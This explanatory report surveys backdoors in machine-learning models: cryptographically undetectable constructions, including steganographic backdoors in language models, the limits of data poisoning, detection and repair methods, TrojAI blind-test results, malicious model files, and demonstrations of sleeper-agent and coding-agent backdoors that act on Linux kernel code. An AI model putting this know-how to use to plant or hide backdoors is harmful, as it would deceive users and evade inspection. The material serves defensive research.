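Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build any network as three identical copies that vote on the answer. Changing a single weight affects at most one vote, which cannot change the answer, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. An inspector could also see this structure.

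### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box result concerns random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by random weights g, adds the results and a random shift b, and takes a cosine. Training chooses only the weights w that combine the cosines:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The attacker follows this method on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers. They choose a secret list of numbers s and draw each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is almost exactly a whole number plus a half, such as 1.5 or −0.5. Adding s to an input then moves every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. Suppose an application gives cosines of 0.6 and −0.2, each with a weight of 1, for a total of 0.4. Adding s changes the total to −0.4, which flips the answer.

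To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish the attacker's random numbers from honestly generated ones. This is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). Anyone who could solve it efficiently could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Under that assumption, a tester who has all the weights and the training data still can't detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for one-layer networks with a more common activation function, using a different assumption.

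Anyone who sees both an original input and its triggered version can trigger this backdoor on other inputs, because the secret s is the difference between the two.

### What this means for certifying robustness

Suppose a training method produced models with no adversarial examples. If an attacker planted an undetectable backdoor in such a model, every input would have an adversarial example. Any efficient test that passed the honestly trained model would also have to pass the backdoored one, because otherwise it would detect the backdoor. So no efficient test could certify that a finished model from an untrusted trainer is robust.

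This argument covers every training method when the test only queries the model, but only methods with a white-box undetectable backdoor when the test reads the weights. Random Fourier features is one such method, even when the trainer chooses the final weights using a procedure designed to guarantee robustness.

### How far the theorems reach

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proofs apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which defines what a clean model looks like. The weights of an ordinary trained network follow no known distribution, so the proofs do not establish whether a backdoor in one would be detectable.

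The random-feature backdoor also gives the attacker little advantage, even though it is undetectable. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

The theorems also don't show that data poisoning can plant such backdoors. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that poisoning can't plant a backdoor whose triggers follow a rule that is too hard to learn. Suppose an attacker labels training examples as triggered or normal according to a secret rule. If the trained model then applies the rule correctly to new inputs, training has learned the rule from the labelled examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples could recover it by running the same training. This training therefore can't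 plant a rule that no efficient method can learn, such as the rule that determines whether a signature is valid.

The proof assumes that the secret rule influences training only through the labels, so it does not cover an attacker who edits weights or chooses the random numbers. Kaneko cites one such attack, a 2024 method that writes cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer.

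Kaneko tested the theory on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table gives the accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

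| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models learned 82–87% of their training examples under the hard rule, but this didn't help them with new lists. With only 16 numbers, the rule may not be cryptographically hard, so the experiment mainly shows that ordinary training can't learn it. Three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, behaved like the easy rule, with accuracy of 79–90% for the attacker and 80–88% for the defender.

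The defender in these tests had thousands of labelled triggers, which a tester with a suspect model usually lacks. In another experiment, Kaneko gave the planted answer to PICCOLO, the trigger-reconstruction method for text, used it to find likely triggers, and labelled them by the model's behaviour. When the trigger was one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings that all had to appear together, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not deciding whether a model has a backdoor.

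### Deep and obfuscated networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must have random weights that stay fixed during training, and it must output fewer values than it takes in. The later layers must roughly preserve distances. The inputs must be whole numbers.

The attacker picks a secret list z of 1s and −1s and chooses the first layer so that its output for z is almost zero. Adding z to an input then hardly changes the model's output. For example, if a layer computes 0.9a − 0.4b + 0.5c and z is (1, 1, −1), the input (3, 1, 2) and the same input plus z, (4, 2, 1), both give 3.3. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which a small change to the input has a large effect on the output. An attacker could use this to make a system treat two different inputs as the same.

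Anyone could find z for three inputs by trying all eight combinations, but finding it for thousands of inputs is infeasible if the lattice problems are hard. For a layer that reduces 10,000 values to 100, the best known fast algorithm finds a list whose output is about a tenth of the usual size, ignoring constant factors. The attacker's list gives an output about 10^30 times smaller than usual.

Honest random layers also have such lists by chance, so even a tester with unlimited computing power can't reliably identify a backdoored network. But the tester's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by roughly √(m/n), which is about ten percentage points in this example. Testers with limited computing power can achieve nearly the same advantage, so for them the guarantee is weaker than the original definition.

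In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) proved that a company can plant a backdoor in a network trained by any method, provided that the company obfuscates every network before release. The backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs behave identically, no efficient tester can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

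They extend the method to language models. Text has no insignificant digits in which to hide a signal, so they use steganography, which conceals a message in ordinary-looking text. They assume that a suitable steganographic function exists.

| Result | Models covered | Tester's access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (2022) | Any | Query | One-way functions |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | One hidden layer | Weight | Hard lattice problems |
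| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if obfuscated | Weight | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a fixed random first layer | Weight | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from finding an equivalent |

Indistinguishability obfuscation is possible in theory under well-studied assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the constructions as far from practical. The proof also requires honest models to be obfuscated. Ordinary published models aren't, so an obfuscated one would attract attention.

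Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. If one-way functions didn't exist, almost all modern cryptography would fail. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the lattice assumptions received extensive scrutiny during the selection of quantum-resistant encryption standards. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026) still describes the hardness of CLWE as a conjecture. A fast algorithm for CLWE would undo the proof for random Fourier features, but the signature result would still hold as long as one-way functions exist.

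### Catching a trigger when it arrives

These proofs concern a tester who examines a model in advance. An operator who checks inputs as they arrive has an extra clue, because an attacker eventually has to send a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model f and a distribution of inputs.
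2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that answers the trigger differently from f but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random trigger makes defence possible. An attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look the same.

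The defender collects the suspect model's answers to a random sample of inputs, trains a new model on them, and compares the two models' answers to the input in question. If ε is one in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing none of the altered answers. A model trained on a sample with no altered answers will probably answer as f would. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. The idea comes from earlier work on voting as a defence against poisoned data.

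The method works only if a new model can learn f from so few examples. This depends on the VC dimension of the allowed models, which is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules that approve everyone above some income have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's guaranteed chance of winning is roughly 1 minus the VC dimension times ε, or one half, whichever is higher. Rare triggers, which random testing almost always misses, are therefore easier to catch this way. But large neural networks have such a high VC dimension that ε would have to be tiny.

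Another obstacle is that the general strategy takes exponentially long to run. If a fast algorithm can learn the allowed models from examples, a fast defence also exists. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no fast defence works for all logical circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can compute the same functions as these circuits, so under the same assumptions no fast defence works for every network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, though a trained network may be hard to understand in a looser sense.

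For decision trees with yes-or-no inputs, defending against a backdoor can be faster than learning the tree. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a particular endpoint 20 questions deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers must be about that deep, so the defender can flag any input that goes unusually far down the tree. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than 0.1% of ordinary inputs would go 20 questions deep.

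Real attackers can usually choose their own triggers, so these guarantees cover only backdoor methods that would work with almost any trigger. Christiano and colleagues were interested in a related danger, an AI system that learns to behave well only during training. That system's trigger would not be random either, so they do not expect defences based on learning to transfer easily to this case.

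### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) adapts an older technique for correcting programs that sometimes give wrong answers. The defender runs the model on random inputs rather than on the suspicious input itself, then works out the answer for that input from the results.

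Suppose the correct score is income − 2 × debt, and a backdoored model computes it correctly unless the income ends in 777. An applicant with an income of 50.777 and a debt of 16, both in thousands of dollars, should score 18.777. The defender randomly splits the application into two, such as (30.312, 4) and (20.465, 12). The model scores these 22.312 and −3.535, which add up to 18.777. Neither income ends in 777, so the backdoor has no effect.

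The full method chooses queries that each look like an ordinary input. An accurate model answers most ordinary inputs correctly, so an attacker can have corrupted the answers to only a few. The defender combines the results of several rounds in case one of them includes a corrupted answer. The method needs only query access and makes no assumption about how the attacker built the model.

The approach does require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern. The proofs cover answers close to a linear or polynomial formula, and yes-or-no answers that depend mainly on a few simple patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. There is no comparable formula for deciding whether a photograph shows a stop sign. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

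Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that needs no such formula. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's outputs. If outputs range from −1 to 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

change in the averaged output ≤ (3.84 / σ) × distance between the inputs

With σ = 10, a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 1 can change the averaged output by at most 0.38. But the noise can also raise the average error, by up to 2Lσ√d for inputs spread evenly over a region, where d is the number of input values and L is the fastest rate at which the correct answer changes with distance. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and the limit is about 1,100 × L. This limit guarantees an added error below 0.1 only if L is less than about 0.0001.

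An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that survives it. Noise also fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers throughout the area around a chosen input, and an attacker can do this without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. The splitting method avoids this second problem because it spreads its queries across ordinary inputs instead of clustering them around the suspicious one.

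A customer could also ask for proof that the provider trained the model correctly. Remote attestation can show which model a server is running, while verified training would show that the provider ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Verified training would not stop the random-feature backdoor, because the attacker uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. To prevent this, the customer would have to supply those numbers, demand proof that the provider drew them fairly, or have several servers, at least one of which is honest, generate them together.

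Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The method also requires the customer to know which algorithm and data the provider should use. Many customers hire a provider because they lack that expertise, and Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) left the case of such customers to future research.

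## How well detection works in blind tests and in deployment

Designers usually test their detectors on backdoors they planted themselves. In a blind test, one group builds the models and other groups judge them without having seen them before. The largest such test was TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection. Its rounds ran from June 2020 to December 2024, and Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

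### How TrojAI worked

A test team from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and partner laboratories trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. In most rounds, the team published a training set of models so that competitors could develop detectors, and kept a test set and a holdout set secret.

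Competitors packaged each detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST, which ran it on a machine without internet access and published its scores on the test set. This stopped anyone from finding backdoors by studying a model's answers by hand. But a team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so it could gradually tune a detector to the unseen test set. The test team used the holdout set to check for this.

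The image rounds used coloured polygons and photo filters as triggers. Some triggers worked only on one type of traffic sign, in one position or in one colour. Later rounds covered review classifiers, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models. In one object-detection example, a patch on a zebra made the network miss that zebra but still find the others. The test team also gave competitors fewer and fewer training models, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round.

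### Scores by round

Reese and colleagues describe trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. The table lists the ROC-AUC of the teams that used it in selected rounds.

| Round | Task | Models in test set | ROC-AUC by team |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 288 | 0.93, 0.90, 0.61 |
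| March 2021 | Review classification | 504 | 0.95, 0.94 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 360 | 0.92, 0.84 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 216 | 0.86 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 238 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detection | 120 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic classification | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 1.00, 1.00 |

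The scores overstate how well the method works because Reese and colleagues list them only for the 17 rounds in which teams applied it successfully, a little more than half of the total.

The perfect scores on language models are weaker evidence than they look. If half of the 12 models had backdoors, each score is based on only 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The triggers were also unusually easy to find. One was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", which the model had seen so often in training that it completed the phrase whenever it received the word "mercury". The test team later switched to backdoors that change the meaning of an answer without dictating its exact words. In one, the model answers the question correctly and then adds an advertisement for an invented product related to the question. The listed trigger-reconstruction scores do not include the round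 with these backdoors.

### Detectors that fit one round

Reese and colleagues tested whether detectors generalized by taking detectors from three image-classification rounds and running each on the models from the other two. The ARM-UCSD team did well on the December 2020 models it had prepared for but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team improved with each round, and its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December 2020 ones.

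Detectors also overfitted to the published training models. In the February 2021 round, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers submitted three versions in a row that did very well on the training set but poorly on both hidden sets. The next version did worse on the training set but better on the hidden sets, and met the round's target. In the submissions that Reese and colleagues examined, detectors did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so teams had apparently not used repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the test set.

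A further analysis found that many detectors still worked well when the architecture or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to other details, including the learning rate and length of the model's training, its accuracy and the type of trigger. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger often doesn't know these details, so they can't adjust a detector to them.

### Combining detectors

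Different detectors may make different mistakes, so combining them could help. For nine rounds, Reese and colleagues trained a program to combine the probabilities that the best detectors had assigned to each model into a single prediction. They tried two versions, one using linear regression and the other using a support vector machine, a standard classifier that can also predict numbers.

They measured the results by cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct verdict. A detector that always gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69. On the test sets, one of the two combinations had the lowest loss in every round. The holdout sets gave a less consistent result:

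| Round | Best single detector | Linear regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2, images | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3, images | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4, images | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5, reviews | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6, reviews | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7, names in text | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8, question answering | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
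| 9, mixed language tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

A combination of detectors beat the best single detector in five of the nine rounds. In two others, one of the combinations did worse than answering 50% every time. Between the test and holdout sets, the loss of the two combinations changed by 51% and 60% on average, compared with 14% for the best single detectors, which suggests that the combining step overfitted.

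Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team. But even across teams, the average correlation between the detectors' probabilities was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the round and the set, so a second detector added less information than an independent one would have.

### Weaker backdoors

TrojAI's planted triggers were reliable because the test team left out models whose backdoors often failed. A real attacker may not need such reliability. A trigger that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts, since 1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97.

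Reese and colleagues ran existing detectors on some of the models that the test team had left out. In the question-answering round of August 2023, a backdoor had to score above 0.75 for effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be included. Most of the weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Detectors found them almost as well as the stronger ones, with a median loss in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

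In the April 2024 language-model round, four teams' detectors scored 1.00 in the official test, in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On a set of 12 models with less reliable triggers, the four scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few to measure the decline precisely, but enough to show that detectors with the same perfect score can differ greatly on backdoors that the official test left out.

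### Natural backdoors

Reese and colleagues suspected that some of TrojAI's false alarms came from accidental shortcuts that clean models learn, which they call natural trojans or natural vulnerabilities. In their hypothetical example, a classifier for aerial photographs has learned to associate football pitches with schools, so an army could disguise a base by building a pitch on it. The pitch would act as a trigger even though nobody had tampered with the classifier.

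To find clean models that might have such flaws, the researchers looked for those that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up 4–14% of the clean models in nine of the twelve rounds they examined, and at most 3% in the other three. In some rounds, the misjudged models had received stronger training against adversarial examples than other clean models. In the March 2021 round, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used in that round. Training on those reviews may encourage shortcuts, or the detectors may have handled models trained on them badly.

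The researchers then tested whether clean traffic-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round had flaws as strong as planted backdoors. They optimised patches to make each clean or backdoored classifier give a wrong answer. Some of the patches for backdoored classifiers reproduced the planted trigger. The other patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored classifiers. Among these, no small patch on the sign itself worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

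Reese and colleagues concluded that natural flaws did not appear to have distorted the scores in that round. However, the round was a poor choice for studying false alarms, because only one of its 108 clean models was misjudged. The experiment shows that planted triggers can be stronger than natural ones, but it doesn't explain the false alarms in rounds where they were common.

### Why most alarms could be false

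About half of the models in TrojAI had backdoors. The share is probably far lower on a public model-sharing site, so an alarm there is more likely to be false. Suppose a site scans 100,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors. Assume a detection rate of 88%, the rate Microsoft's scanner achieved on fixed-answer backdoors, and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
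| Backdoored models | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean models | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Of the 1,087 flags, 88 are correct, or about 8%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

A small test can't establish a false positive rate that low. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (the one-sided 95% upper bound, since 0.79^13 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, the site would wrongly flag more than 20,000 models. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean models with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take almost 3,000.

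A second scan of the flagged models could reduce the share of false alarms. If another detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both scans would flag about 77 backdoored models and ten clean ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right. But the results of TrojAI's detectors tended to agree, and a natural backdoor could cause both scans to flag a clean model.

The same detector is much more useful when investigators already have reason to suspect tampering. If they scan 100 models from a supplier who has tampered before, and 20 of them have backdoors, the detector should produce about 18 correct alarms and one false alarm.

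### Repairing a flagged model

An owner may prefer to repair a flagged model instead of discarding it, but repairs can damage clean models that a detector has wrongly flagged. TrojAI tested repair methods on 24 hidden image classifiers. A simple method that removes selected weights left triggers working 24% of the time and untampered classifiers only 51% accurate on ordinary images. The best of the three methods tested corrects the classifier's activations on each input by comparing them with its activations on 300 reference images. It cut triggers' success rate to 7% and left untampered classifiers 98% accurate.

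TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before repair)

For example, a repair that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so only the loss of accuracy counts. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that the whole backdoor is gone.

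### Malicious code in model files

Outside research, people use the term "backdoored model" for two things. One is a model file that contains an ordinary malicious program. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can include instructions that run as soon as someone loads the file, which lets an attacker take over the computer. The other is a learned backdoor, which exists only in the values of the weights. A format that stores only numbers and descriptions of them, such as safetensors, prevents attacks that run code on loading but not learned backdoors.

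Attackers have put malicious code in publicly shared model files. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site. One of them opened a connection that let an outsider control the victim's computer. Security researchers may have uploaded some of these models as experiments. A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's pickle scanner had not flagged. Both companies found the attacks by examining code in the files, which doesn't require knowing how the model behaves.

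Hugging Face runs the antivirus program ClamAV, looks for dangerous instructions in pickle files, and displays results from outside scanners, including those of JFrog and Protect AI. Some scanners also recognise suspicious changes to a network's architecture. These checks are not designed to find a planted behaviour in otherwise normal weights. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, describe learned backdoors as nearly invisible to code review and to static analysis, which examines a program without running it.

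### Confirmed tampering outside research

The best-documented tampering with models in real use is the substitution by resellers described earlier, which researchers exposed by comparing answers. Substitution changes which model a customer reaches without planting anything in the model's weights.

People have also tampered with training. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of launch because users had led it to write offensive messages. The MITRE ATLAS catalogue lists this as a case of poisoning. The messages were public, so people could notice them without a detector. Reese and colleagues also cite a Reuters report about an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. The intern had legitimate access, so defences against outside intruders would not have helped.

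The Poison Fountain study found poisoned documents in public web archives too, but nobody has shown that they changed a model. None of these incidents involved a secret trigger that a model had learned. Attackers may rarely use learned backdoors, since stealing a password or hiding malicious code in a file is easier. Victims may also fail to notice such backdoors, and the main model-sharing site does not routinely look for them.

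### Recent demonstrations

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, one of several demonstrations of model tampering, describes models trained to repair security flaws in software. The models only make the repair on ordinary projects, but on code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also insert a line that prints "Hacked". That line is harmless, but an attacker could train a model to insert a dangerous one.

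The kernel's file paths and coding style trigger this backdoor, so there is no secret word for a scanner to find. The models' training included other C projects and other operating-system kernels so that those would not trigger it. A tester could find the backdoor by giving a model code from the kernel and reading the result, but would first have to think of trying that project.

Microsoft published two pieces of research on related attacks in November 2026. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, and that leading AI agents can find the unusual edits in the weights. Microsoft has not yet seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026).

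The second, *Trained to betray* by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), concerns coding agents, which can write programs and run commands on a user's computer. It describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own code on someone else's machine.

A checkpoint with a learned backdoor may contain only numbers and pass every malware scan. If those numbers make an agent run a harmful command, the result can be the same as if the file had contained malicious code. Restricting which commands an agent may run would limit the damage even if nobody had detected the backdoor.

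Security companies are also developing checks for customers to use before they deploy a model. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage check for models fine-tuned with LoRA. People often share LoRA's added weights separately from the main model, so installing one small file can add a backdoor to a model that a company trusts.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

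Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires protection against poisoning for high-risk systems, which include most systems for judging whether a person can repay a loan. Their technical protections must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. This covers poisoned loan records and a backdoor in a model that the supplier bought and built on. The article also covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, even one that hasn't been tampered with.

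Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Separate rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act says pose systemic risk. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required their providers to test them, including adversarially, and to protect both the models and the computers that run them with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's power to fine these providers began a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

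The Act does not require a particular backdoor scanner or set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate. Providers must decide which measures are appropriate and be able to justify their choice to regulators.
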